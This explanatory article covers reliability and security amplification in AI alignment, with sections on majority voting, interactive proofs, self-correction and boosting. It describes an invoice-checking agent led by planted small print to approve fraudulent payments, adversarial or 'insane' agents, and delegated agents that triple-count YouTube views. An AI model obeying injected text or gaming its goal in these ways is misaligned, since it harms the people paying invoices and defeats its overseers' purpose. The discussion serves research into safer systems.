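# Reliability amplification and security amplification: combining many calls to an AI system so that it fails less often and is harder to exploit

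## Two kinds of failure and the problem the proposals address

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two problems in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems try to do what their users want. The researcher Paul Christiano posed them within a week of each other in October 2016. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining many calls to an agent that usually behaves well into a system that is about as capable but misbehaves far less often. Security amplification is the problem of combining many calls to an agent that usually behaves well, but that certain inputs can corrupt, into a system for which such inputs are much harder to find.

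An agent here is anything that maps what it observes to an answer or an action. It could be a language model, a chess program, or a person with an hour to think. A call is one run of the agent on one input.

### Random failures and input-triggered failures

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check invoices before it pays them. On one invoice, the agent misreads the total and approves a bill ten times too large. A clerk runs the same invoice through again, and the agent catches the mistake, as it does on the next fifty runs. The first approval was a random failure. It came from chance in how the agent produces its output and would probably not recur. Another invoice contains a line of small print that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the company to approve the payment, so it approves that invoice on every run. This is an input-triggered failure, and someone may have written the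 small print to cause it.

The failure probability ε is the chance, over the agent's own randomness, that one call behaves badly on a given input. With random failure, ε is small but not zero on every input. With input-triggered failure, ε is close to 1 on a few inputs, no matter how low it is on the others. An ordinary test score does not distinguish the two. An agent that fails 1% of the time on every invoice scores about 99%, and so does an agent that always fails on one invoice in a hundred and never on the rest.

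Repetition does distinguish the two agents. If the company runs each invoice three times and takes the majority verdict, the failure rate of the agent with scattered errors falls from 1% to about 0.03%, provided the runs fail independently. The agent that always fails on one particular invoice in a hundred still fails on that invoice. Where ε is above one half, voting makes failure more likely, raising a 60% chance of failure to 65%.

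The agents also differ when someone tries to exploit them. The agent with scattered errors still fails 1% of the time, whoever sends the invoices. But a fraudster who finds an invoice that always gets past the other agent can send it every day, and the 99% score no longer predicts the losses. Christiano therefore preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how often one turns up.

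### Iterated amplification

Both problems arose as parts of iterated amplification, a larger scheme for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot do or judge themselves. Training normally needs someone to demonstrate the right answer or score the system's attempts. For a task such as setting economic policy, nobody can do either reliably, and waiting years to see how the policy turned out makes learning very slow.

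Christiano proposed getting around this by building the signal from easier pieces. In a small example from 2016, a question-answering system cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person therefore asks it three easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The system returns a method and two figures, 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and three calls have answered a question that a single call could not. This general step, in which many calls to a weak, fast agent make up a slower and more capable one, is called capability amplification.

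The slowness compounds if the step is repeated. If each round combines ten calls, two rounds need a hundred calls per question and ten rounds need ten billion. So after each round, developers train a fast model to imitate the slow combined system, which is called distillation, and use the fast model as the agent for the next round. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of the scheme by another writer that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, likens the cycle to two steps forward and one step back, since the distilled model is stronger than the previous agent but weaker than the combination it learned from. The FAQ adds that the training involves more than imitation, a point it says is commonly misread. In the full proposal, the combined system also helps to reward the new model, questions it about its reasoning, and penalises it heavily for anything subversive.

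Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. At the start the model answered at random, so its answers were no help. It first learned to answer the questions that needed no breaking down. Those answers then helped produce answers to slightly harder questions, and so on. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question.

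The experiments provide little evidence about error. They used a hand-written program in place of the human, so they could not show whether people can break real tasks into parts, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out. The program also had no human-like lapses, so the experiments left open how a fallible overseer's lapses would spread through the rounds.

### How errors accumulate

The salt and sugar answer depended on every figure that went into it. If the system had given 36 grams for salt instead of 360, the person would have wrongly concluded that sugar was more than fifty times as soluble, even with correct arithmetic. The more calls a combination makes, the more chances there are for an error like this.

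If ten calls each fail 1% of the time, independently, and any one failure spoils the result, all ten succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the combination fails about 9.6% of the time. In general, a combination of n such calls, each with failure probability ε, fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to nε when nε is small.

If the model distilled from this combination copies its failure rate along with its abilities, the next round combines ten calls that each fail 9.6% of the time. That new combination in effect depends on a hundred of the original calls and fails 63% of the time. After a third round, the failure rate is above 99.99%. Starting with an agent ten thousand times more reliable delays this by only four rounds. With an initial failure rate of one in a million, the combination reaches 63% in the sixth round instead of the second.

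This estimate depends less on the assumption of independence than one might expect. Regardless of how the ten calls' failures are correlated, the combination fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and the rate is close to 1% only if the calls nearly always fail together.

The assumption that any failure spoils the result is stronger. A figure of 350 grams for salt would have done no harm, and a sensible person would have queried a figure of 36 kilograms. One could also design the combination to check its parts and survive a bad one. Christiano agreed, but argued that inventing a method that both adds capability and keeps errors down is strictly harder than finding a separate method for errors, and that it made sense to split the work in two.

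How much a model copies errors during distillation also depends on how it is trained. A model that learns by imitation will tend to pick up the faults of what it imitates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for each action, is less prone to this. If scores range from 0 to 1, an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average score by only 0.01, and a well-trained model would still avoid seriously bad actions. But if the model has learned imperfectly, some chance of a bad decision will remain, and the next round of combining calls will multiply it.

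### What counts as behaving badly

The salt example involves a wrong fact, but Christiano was mainly concerned with something worse, an agent that stops trying to help. He calls an agent benign when it is not working against its user, though a benign agent may still be slow, ignorant or mistaken. In his statement of reliability amplification, the agent is benign with probability 1 − ε and may otherwise be an outright adversary. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a milder problem, turning an agent that answers correctly 80% of the time into a system that is correct with arbitrarily high probability. The difference matters for the calculation above, which assumes that one failure spoils the whole result. That assumption is more reasonable for adversaries than for slips, because an adversary among ten calls can pick the error that does the most damage and is hardest to notice.

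Being benign may also not be enough. When well-meaning assistants delegate to one another, the assistant a hundred layers down may have a badly distorted idea of what the user wanted. Christiano therefore wants every round to preserve a stronger property, which he calls being corrigible. A corrigible agent is honest and cooperative towards the user, is willing to help notice and correct mistakes, including its own, and asks when it is unsure what the user would approve of. According to the FAQ, Christiano expects this property to reinforce itself, because an agent that is already somewhat corrigible will want to become more so. The FAQ acknowledges that he may be wrong, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole programme. Self-reinforcement also doesn't protect against a sudden breakdown, because an agent that an odd input has driven "insane", in the FAQ's word, is no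 longer corrigible and has no wish to recover.

An agent seems more likely to lose its good intentions because of a particular input than at random. If that is always true, security amplification is the real problem and reliability amplification would add little. But chance could also play a part, because language models choose their words partly at random, and an unlucky choice early in a long answer can make the rest go wrong. How often this would make a helpful agent hostile, rather than just confused, is an open question.

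The FAQ describes another problem that fits neither category. One group of agents, asked to raise YouTube's revenue, proposes raising the number of views. A second group pursues that goal without knowing the reason for it, and meets it by counting every view three times. Each agent competently did what it was told, but the system as a whole worked against its purpose. Making the individual calls more reliable would not obviously fix this.

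### The gap between usual and dependable performance

AI systems have improved enormously since 2016, but they still have small failure rates on simple questions. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published on 24 November, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries at every variant in a family, they averaged 86%, with the best at 92.4% and the fifth at 80.5%. Given four tries, the same five models solved every family at least once, so lack of ability does not explain their failures.

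The benchmark overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The test also measures only whether answers are correct, so a wrong answer is no sign of bad intent. The results are relevant to Christiano's problems because they show the gap between a system that is usually right and one that somebody could build on without checking.

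The results also help show which kind of failure is occurring. A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four on each variant. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had fallen at random across all the questions, it would have passed about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in fewer families. On average, the families it failed contain between four and five wrong answers out of 16. The model answers most questions reliably but gets a few wrong repeatedly. Those few fall between the misread total and the small print on the invoice, because a second run will sometimes correct the answer, but much less often than the overall score of 97.8% would suggest.

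## Reducing error by repetition in randomized algorithms and interactive proofs

Computer scientists were repeating unreliable computations to get reliable answers long before language models existed. Many algorithms make random choices that sometimes lead to a wrong answer. BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the standard class of problems that such algorithms can solve. A yes-or-no problem is in BPP if some randomized algorithm answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every input.

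The figure of 1/3 is arbitrary. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 16*, proves that running an algorithm many times and returning the majority answer makes it almost perfectly reliable, as long as the algorithm is right clearly more than half the time on every input.

### Majority voting

Suppose the algorithm runs n times and is right with probability at least 2/3 each time. On average, at least 2n/3 of the answers are right. The majority is wrong only if at most n/2 answers are right, which is at least n/6 below that average.

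Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that such shortfalls are rare. If n independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, their sum falls t or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2t²/n). Setting t = n/6 gives a bound of exp(−n/18), so every 18 extra runs divide it by about 2.7. It takes about 1,250 runs (18 × 100 × ln 2) to bring the bound below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million trillion trillion.

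The bound is slightly pessimistic, and an exact calculation gives about 1,120 runs. The error falls slowly at first, from 33% with one run to 26% with three and 12% with eleven. With 101 runs it is about 0.03%.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much better the algorithm is than guessing. If it is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the bound becomes exp(−2γ²n), so halving the margin γ quadruples the number of runs. An algorithm that is right 51% of the time needs about 347,000 runs to bring the bound down to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the margin shrinks exponentially as inputs get longer, the number of runs grows exponentially, which makes voting impractical.

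The calculation assumes that each run uses fresh random bits. If all 1,250 runs start from the same random seed, they all give the same answer, and the majority vote is no more reliable than a single run. If the runs' errors are only partly correlated, the benefit of voting falls between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that the votes are always counted correctly, which is not true in a computer built entirely from faulty parts.

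The other assumption is that the error bound holds for every input, so that no input makes the algorithm fail more often than the bound allows. If this is true, the majority vote will almost certainly be right even when an attacker studies the algorithm's code and chooses the worst input, as long as the attacker cannot predict the random bits.

Language models usually meet the first condition, because developers can sample a new answer on each run. The second is much harder to establish, because a model with a good average score can still get a few questions wrong on most runs.

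If an algorithm's error probability is bounded on every input, enough repetition makes its random bits unnecessary. Fixing the random seed normally turns random failures into input-triggered ones, because the algorithm then fails every time on any input for which that seed gives a wrong answer. But suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, each 100 bits long, and about 2,500 runs reduce the error probability on each to at most 2⁻²⁰⁰. A randomly chosen set of seeds for those runs then fails on an average of at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ inputs. Since this average is less than one, some set of seeds must fail on no inputs. Bun uses this argument to show that a fixed circuit can replace the algorithm for inputs of any given length, although the argument gives no practical way to find the right seeds.

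### When a single "no" is enough

Some algorithms can be wrong in only one direction. The Miller–Rabin primality test uses a randomly chosen number to look for proof that the number being tested is not prime. If the number is not prime, each run fails to find proof with probability at most 1/4. No vote is needed, because one run that finds proof is enough. The test is wrong only if the number is not prime and every run fails to find proof, and after 50 runs the chance of that is at most (1/4)⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

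The table gives the number of runs that guarantee an error below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, using Hoeffding's bound for the majority vote.

| Chance that one run is wrong | Majority vote | One reliable "no" is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 555 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 1,248 | 64 |
| 49% | about 347,000 | 98 |
| 99% | impossible | 6,897 |

The last row shows why a conclusive "no" is useful, because a single one is enough to reject. If a checker finds a real fault only once in a hundred tries, a majority vote over its runs would almost always miss the fault, but enough runs would almost certainly find it at least once.

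This works only if the "no" is conclusive. If a checker with a miss rate of 1/3 also raises a false alarm 1% of the time, it would reject 47% of faultless inputs over 64 runs. The method therefore suits tasks where a fault can be demonstrated. For example, an AI agent looking for bugs can produce an input that makes a program crash, and anyone can run the program to confirm it. A report that an invoice looks suspicious can't be confirmed this way.

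### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has limited computing power but can toss coins. Errors here may come from a dishonest prover, whereas the errors discussed so far came from chance.

A colour-blind verifier holds two balls that feel identical, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, so the verifier accepts a false claim half the time. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted.

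In sequential repetition, the verifier repeats the test, waiting for each answer before she tosses the next coin. The prover can use what he remembers from earlier rounds, but each new toss is independent of them. A lying prover therefore still has at most a one-half chance of passing each round, and at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 100 rounds. This bound holds even if his lies depend on one another, because the probabilities multiply as a result of the verifier's random tosses.

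Running a hundred rounds one after another takes a hundred exchanges of messages. Parallel repetition is faster because the verifier sends all her questions at once, and she accepts only if every answer is right. Against a single prover with unlimited computing power, the error probabilities still multiply. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) notes that they may not multiply if the prover's computing power is limited or if there are two provers.

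### Two provers

A verifier questions two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects, so that neither can adjust its answers to fit the other's. Two provers can convince a verifier of far more than one can, at least over many rounds. Researchers wanted to know whether a single round would be enough, so they asked whether parallel repetition could reduce the error without adding rounds, as *Product theorems via semidefinite programming* (2008) recounts.

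In *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, Raz describes the setting as a game in which a verifier draws a pair of questions at random and sends one to each of two players. The players can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the game starts. They win if their answers together satisfy a fixed rule, and the value of the game is their highest possible probability of winning. In the repeated game, the verifier draws n pairs of questions independently, and the players must win all n games. If a single game has value v, the repeated game can have a value greater than vⁿ, although researchers at first conjectured that it would always equal vⁿ.

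*A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* describes a game, found by Uriel Feige, whose value does not fall when it is played twice. Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. Each must name one of the two players and state that player's bit, and they win if their answers match and are correct. Whichever player they name, the other has to guess that player's bit, so they can win at most half the time.

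Now they play two games at once. Both name Alice in the first game and Bob in the second. Alice answers with her first-game bit in both games, so in the second game it is her guess for Bob's bit. Bob answers with his second-game bit in both games, so in the first game it is his guess for Alice's bit. If these two bits are equal, all four answers are correct and they win both games. Otherwise they lose both. The bits match with probability one half, so they win both games half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

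Each game alone is as hard as before, but the players have made both games depend on the same coincidence, so they either win both or lose both. Their failures are perfectly correlated even though the verifier drew her questions independently.

The trick works only because each player sees both questions before answering either. If a different pair of players handled each game and saw only that game's questions, the chance of winning both would be at most 1/4, even if all four had agreed on a plan in advance. This is a reason to run each check in a separate call to an AI model instead of putting them all into one prompt, though separate calls to the same model can still share a weakness.

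### How fast parallel repetition works

Raz proved in the 1990s that for any game with a value below 1, parallel repetition makes the value fall exponentially with the number of repetitions. The fall is often slower than vⁿ. If the original value is 1 − ε, where ε here is the players' smallest chance of losing, the repeated value is at most (1 − εᶜ) raised to a power proportional to n/s, where s is the length of the players' answers and c is a constant.

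In the original proof the constant was 32, so with ε = 0.1 each repetition might reduce the players' winning probability by only about one part in 10³². Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, simplified the proof and reduced the constant to 3, but his explicit bound still guarantees a value below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for Feige's game only after about 13 million repetitions, whereas sequential repetition would need 100. The bound is probably far from tight for this game, but 100 parallel repetitions are not enough. The players can win n games with probability 2^(−n/2) by using Feige's trick on each pair of games, so the verifier needs at least 200.

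The main step of the proof is to show that, even when the players win some of the games, there is another game that they win with probability not much above v. Suppose instead that, when they win a certain set of games, they win each remaining game with probability far above v. They could then play a single game by putting its questions in one of the remaining positions, making up questions for all the other positions, and answering with their strategy for n games. They would win it with probability above v, which is impossible by the definition of v. The difficult part, which Holenstein made much shorter, is to show that the players can make up matching questions without communicating, using only random bits that they share in advance.

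Repetition cannot always reduce error quickly. In the odd cycle game, two players try to convince a verifier that a ring of m points can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. This is impossible when m is odd, but the players can colour the ring with only one clash, which the verifier will probably not check. Raz showed that catching them takes on the order of m² repetitions, rather than m, because their chance of being caught grows only with the square root of the number of repetitions. For a ring of 1,001 points, that is about a million repetitions instead of a thousand.

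Parallel repetition has been useful despite this, mainly for proving that problems are hard. The PCP theorem implies that, for a certain kind of two-player game, it is NP-hard to distinguish games with value 1 from games with value at most 0.9. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Repeating the games lowers the 0.9 bound to any positive constant, and many proofs that even approximate solutions are hard to find start from this stronger version. The unique games conjecture makes a similar claim about games in which each answer from one player is compatible with exactly one answer from the other. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes.

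### Avoiding the bad inputs

None of these methods helps when an algorithm is always wrong on a particular input. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a method called self-correction that does help for some problems. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it.

Suppose a program P is meant to multiply each number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep only the last two digits. It is correct on every input except 13, where it is always wrong.

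We can pick a random number r, say 40, and ask for P(53) and P(40) instead of P(13). The program correctly returns 71 and 80. Subtracting gives −9, which becomes 91 when the numbers wrap around at 100. This is the correct answer for 13, the one input that the program always gets wrong.

This works because the function f that P is meant to compute is linear: f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). If r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r, whatever x is. If P is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, then P(r) and P(x + r) are each wrong with probability δ. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2δ, whether or not the two errors are independent. So for every x, P(x + r) − P(r) equals f(x) with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

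In the example, δ is 1%. The method fails on 13 only when r is 0, which makes the program compute P(13) and P(0), or when r is 13, which makes it compute P(26) and P(13). These are two of the 100 choices of r, so the failure probability is exactly 2δ.

An input that always failed now fails 2% of the time, and the failures depend on a fresh random choice, so majority voting can correct them. Three attempts reduce the error to about 0.12%, and 53 attempts bring it below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A single attempt can now occasionally fail on inputs where P never failed, but the vote corrects these failures too. The guarantee requires δ to be below 1/4, since otherwise 2δ could reach one half.

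Self-correction also defends against attack. Even an attacker who knows exactly which inputs the program gets wrong cannot steer it towards them without knowing r. Each of the two numbers the program receives is completely random on its own, so neither alone contains any information about x.

Someone still has to establish that δ is small. Comparing P with a second program may not be enough because, as Warmbrand points out, the second programmer may well have made the same mistake. A tester can instead use the same structure to check P without knowing any of the right answers, by picking random numbers x and y and checking whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). A program that multiplied by 8 would also pass this check, so the tester also confirms that adding 1 to the input adds 7 to the output. For multiplication with a fixed remainder, the version Warmbrand gives almost always accepts programs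 that are wrong on at most one input in 864, and almost always rejects those that are wrong on at least one in 16. It may accept or reject programs with error rates in between.

Random self-reducibility is the property that makes self-correction possible. A function has it if its value at any input can easily be computed from its values at a few other inputs, each of which is random on its own. Integer, matrix and polynomial multiplication all have this property, although the number of random inputs varies. Multiplying two integers this way takes four calls because each number must be split in two, so the chance of a wrong result can be as high as 4δ.

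Most tasks that people give to AI systems have no known structure of this kind. Protecting the company against the invoice with misleading small print would require replacing it with a few random invoices whose correct verdicts together determine the verdict on the original, and nobody knows how to do that. Rewording the invoice is not a substitute, because the new version must keep the same meaning, and the meaning may be what misleads the agent. A reworded fraudulent invoice is also not a typical invoice, so the agent's low average error rate is weak evidence of how it will judge that invoice.

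## Boosting: turning weak learners into a strong one

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that train new rules on the cases that earlier rules got wrong. It can therefore correct mistakes that an algorithm makes every time, which repeating the algorithm cannot do.

In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learner that does slightly better than chance can always be turned into one that is almost always right. A learner is an algorithm that takes labelled examples, such as invoices correctly marked "genuine" or "fraudulent", and produces a rule for labelling new ones. Given enough examples and time, a strong learner can produce a rule with an error rate below any level the user chooses. A weak learner's rule only has to be slightly more accurate than random guessing. Both must run in reasonable time and succeed with high probability, whatever the mix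 of examples.

A rule's error is the share of cases it gets wrong, not the chance that it fails on any one case.

### Why voting over reruns can fail

An obvious approach, running the weak learner many times on fresh examples and letting the resulting rules vote, can fail. Kearns (1988) gave a small example in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*.

Suppose an invoice form has five boxes, and an invoice is valid if the first box is ticked. The learner starts with a rule that requires all five ticks. Whenever it sees a valid invoice missing one of the required ticks, it drops that requirement, and it stops once its rule accepts noticeably more than half of valid invoices. Among valid invoices, 51% lack only the second tick, 24% only the third, 24% only the fourth and 1% only the fifth. About half of all runs see an invoice without the second tick straight away, drop that requirement and stop.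 Nearly every run stops before it sees an invoice without the fifth tick. A majority vote across runs therefore rejects the 1% of valid invoices that lack the fifth tick, however many runs are included.

Kearns suggested training later runs on the failures of earlier ones, and proved that this works for learners that err in only one direction. Suppose a learner's rules never reject a genuine invoice but catch only 10% of frauds. Each new run trains on the frauds that all earlier rules missed, and the final system accepts an invoice only if every rule accepts it. If each rule catches 10% of the remaining frauds, 44 rules leave fewer than 1% of the frauds undetected. Kearns left open whether any worthwhile improvement was possible for learners that err in both directions.

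### Schapire's three learners

Schapire proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) that any problem with a weak learner also has a strong one. His construction trains three rules and takes their majority vote.

The first learner trains on ordinary examples and produces a rule. To choose each example for the second learner, the algorithm tosses a coin. On heads it looks for an example that the first rule gets right, and on tails for one that the rule gets wrong. The first rule is right on exactly half of the examples chosen this way, so the second learner can beat chance only by finding something the first one missed. The third learner trains only on examples where the first two rules disagree.

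Suppose each rule is wrong 40% of the time on its own mix of examples. Out of 1,000 invoices, the first rule gets 400 wrong and 600 right. The second rule might be wrong on 40% of each group, which is 160 of the invoices the first rule got wrong and 240 of those it got right. Both rules are then wrong on 160 invoices, and they disagree on 480. The third rule breaks the tie on those 480 and gets 40% of them, or 192, wrong. The majority vote is wrong on 160 + 192 = 352 invoices, so the error falls from 40% to 35.2%.

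The second rule might instead share more of the first rule's mistakes, with errors on 60% of the 400 and 20% of the 600. That still averages 40% on the half-and-half mix. Both rules are now wrong on 240 invoices, but they disagree on only 280. The third rule gets 112 of those wrong, so the total is again 352. The increase in shared mistakes is exactly offset by the drop in mistakes on invoices where the first two rules disagree.

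In general, if each rule has error at most ε on its own mix, the majority has error at most 3ε² − 2ε³. Three independent voters with error ε give the same formula, since the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3ε²(1 − ε) and the chance that all three are wrong is ε³. Boosting achieves this bound by choosing the training data, so the rules need not be independent.

The improvement is small, but the algorithm can treat the three-rule majority as a single rule and repeat the construction. The bound falls from 40% to 35.2%, 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8%, 0.24% and then 0.0017%. Those seven levels use up to 3⁷ = 2,187 weak rules.

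Mistakes become harder to find as the rules improve. If a rule is wrong once in a million cases, the algorithm must look through about a million examples to find one mistake. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates the error of the first two rules and stops early if either is good enough.

### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe AdaBoost, a simpler algorithm that they had introduced four years earlier. It keeps one set of m training examples and gives each a weight, starting at 1/m. In each round t, the weak learner produces a rule, and the algorithm adds up the weights of the examples that the rule gets wrong. This sum is the rule's error εₜ. The rule then receives a voting weight

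αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).

AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example the rule got wrong by exp(αₜ) and the weight of each one it got right by exp(−αₜ), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. After the last round, the rules take a weighted vote on each new case.

A rule with an error of 40% gets a voting weight αₜ of about 0.2. The examples it got wrong gain 22% in weight and the others lose 18%, so the ones it got wrong make up half of the total weight. As in Schapire's second step, the latest rule does no better than chance on the reweighted examples. A rule with an error of 10% gets a voting weight of about 1.1, more than five times that of the rule with an error of 40%.

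If every rule beats chance by at least γ, so that its error is at most ½ − γ, then after T rounds the final vote misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples. With γ = 0.1 and T = 500, this bound is exp(−10), or about 0.0045%. In a training set of fewer than 22,000 examples, even one mistake would exceed the bound, so the final vote makes none.

The proof uses the weights without the rescaling. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the rules that were wrong about it had at least half of the voting weight. The increases in that example's weight therefore at least cancel the decreases, so its final weight is at least the 1/m it started with. But the total weight shrinks in every round, by about 2% when the error is 40%. After 500 rounds, so little weight is left that only a tiny fraction of the examples can be wrong.

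The bound exp(−2γ²T) is the same as Hoeffding's for a majority vote over independent runs. AdaBoost achieves it without independence, but only on the training examples. Too many rounds sometimes increase the error on new cases, as the first theoretical bounds suggested, but often that error keeps falling even after the training error has reached zero. Freund and Schapire link this to the way later rounds widen the vote's majority for the correct answer on training examples.

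### What boosting needs

The weak learner must beat chance on every mix of examples that the algorithm constructs, and Kearns showed why an advantage on the original mix is not enough. Suppose 1% of invoices carry a stamp that reveals the correct label, and no efficient method can beat chance on the rest. A learner that reads the stamps and otherwise guesses at random is right 50.5% of the time. But its first two rules agree on every stamped invoice, so the third learner, which trains only on examples where they disagree, gets no stamped invoices and can do no better than chance. Kearns's own version replaces the unstamped invoices with a number-theory problem on which some cryptography depends.

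The labels must also be right. If somebody has marked a genuine invoice as fraudulent, each good rule appears to misclassify it, and AdaBoost increases the invoice's weight each time. After ten rounds in which the rules have errors of 40%, that invoice has about 58 times the weight of one that all ten rules got right. AdaBoost then favours later rules that reproduce the wrong label.

Researchers tried to fix this with algorithms that raise the weights more gently. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a broad class of these algorithms, along with AdaBoost, still fails. For any algorithm in the class, and any rate of random label-flipping between zero and one half, there is a set of four examples that the algorithm could learn perfectly from clean labels, but it gets two of them wrong when it trains on noisy copies.

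Long and Servedio also ran an experiment on 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 yes-or-no features. A simple majority vote of the features always gave the correct label. They flipped 10% of the labels at random and ran 100 rounds of boosting on each data set. AdaBoost's training error averaged 33%, and the best of the gentler algorithms averaged 27%. The simple majority vote would have disagreed only with the flipped labels, about 10% of the total.

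These data sets were designed to be difficult, and some boosting algorithms do tolerate random noise. Instead of adding up votes, these algorithms arrange the rules in a branching structure, where each rule's answer determines which rule to consult next. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) argues that the problem comes from the weighted vote, not from the algorithms or their penalties for mistakes.

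### How far the comparison with reliability amplification goes

Like boosting, reliability amplification starts from a modest advantage and builds on it in rounds. If three calls to an agent fail independently, the error rate of their majority vote follows Schapire's formula. But boosting works by finding where the first rule failed, which requires labels. When a company asks an agent whether to pay a new invoice, nobody has the correct answer to compare with the agent's.

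Without labels, we cannot collect the first call's failures and train a second agent on them. Christiano's scheme instead relies on agents recognising good proposals.

Iterated amplification trains a new model in each round, so boosting could in principle be used in that training. The labels would be the combined system's own answers, and their errors would probably cluster on the inputs that mislead the agent. Long and Servedio's result gives no reason to expect boosting to work with such labels, since it shows that even scattered errors can make boosting fail.

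Developers could also boost an agent on old invoices whose correct verdicts they know. This would be stronger than repetition in one respect, because AdaBoost's bound is the same for a rule that places its errors maliciously as for a clumsy one with the same measured error. But the bound covers only those old invoices, and even a very low error rate on new ones would not rule out a fraudulent invoice that always gets through.

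### Boosting language models

Several groups adapted boosting to language models in 2025. *LLMBoost* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) trains models in a chain. Each new model is trained to favor the right token (a word or part of a word) wherever its predecessor chose a wrong one, and it also receives the predecessor's internal activations. On four sets of arithmetic problems, a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.2% accuracy. Three models voting averaged 69.7%, and three in a chain averaged 72.4%.

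The third model added only 0.9 percentage points to the chain's score, far from the rapid fall in error that AdaBoost's bound describes. Part of the gain may also come from using more computation. A chain of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 80.2% on the same problems, while a single 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.1%, although the chain was 23% faster per token. Chen and colleagues prove that each added model reduces the error, but they assume that the new model corrects its predecessor well enough, which is another form of the weak-learner condition.

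*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the situation that concerned Christiano, in which labels exist only for easier questions. It applies a version of AdaBoost to individual tokens. Each new model has to beat the original pretrained model, because a coin toss is not a useful baseline when a model chooses among thousands of tokens. The boosted group of small models trains on easy questions with known answers, then answers hard questions to provide training data for a larger model. On harder questions from another data set, the group improved by up to 6% and the larger model by 2.28%. The reweighting uses only the easy questions, so the method cannot find the group's mistakes on the hard ones.

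In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a check on the answers. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. In the boosting version, an automatic check keeps the correct solutions. A weak source, which may often be wrong, answers the problems that the model failed, and those answers are also added to the training data. In the experiment, this source was the original Gemma model, with a fixed number of attempts to spread over the failed problems.

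| Training | Mathematics, test accuracy | Programming, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Also weak answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Also weak answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Checking the answers made the largest difference. Concentrating on failed problems, the step most like boosting, added 2.6 points in mathematics and nothing in programming, where there were only 374 training problems. Amin and colleagues also prove that the method eventually answers almost every training problem correctly, even if the weak source is right only a small fraction of the time. The proof assumes a perfect check and a model that fits its training data exactly.

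Without the check, the model was worse after five rounds of training than at the start, so repeated training does not necessarily make a partly competent model more competent. This version did not combine answers, so it does not test reliability amplification.

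## Reliability amplification: three agents deliberate and vote

Christiano's scheme for reliability amplification uses copies of the agent, instead of labelled answers, to judge the agent's proposals. Three copies discuss the decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which action the system takes.

### What it means to be close to benign

Christiano also calls an agent a policy, meaning a complete rule for how the agent responds to whatever it observes. His definition concerns a distribution over policies, which gives each one a probability. Starting an agent means drawing one policy at random according to these probabilities.

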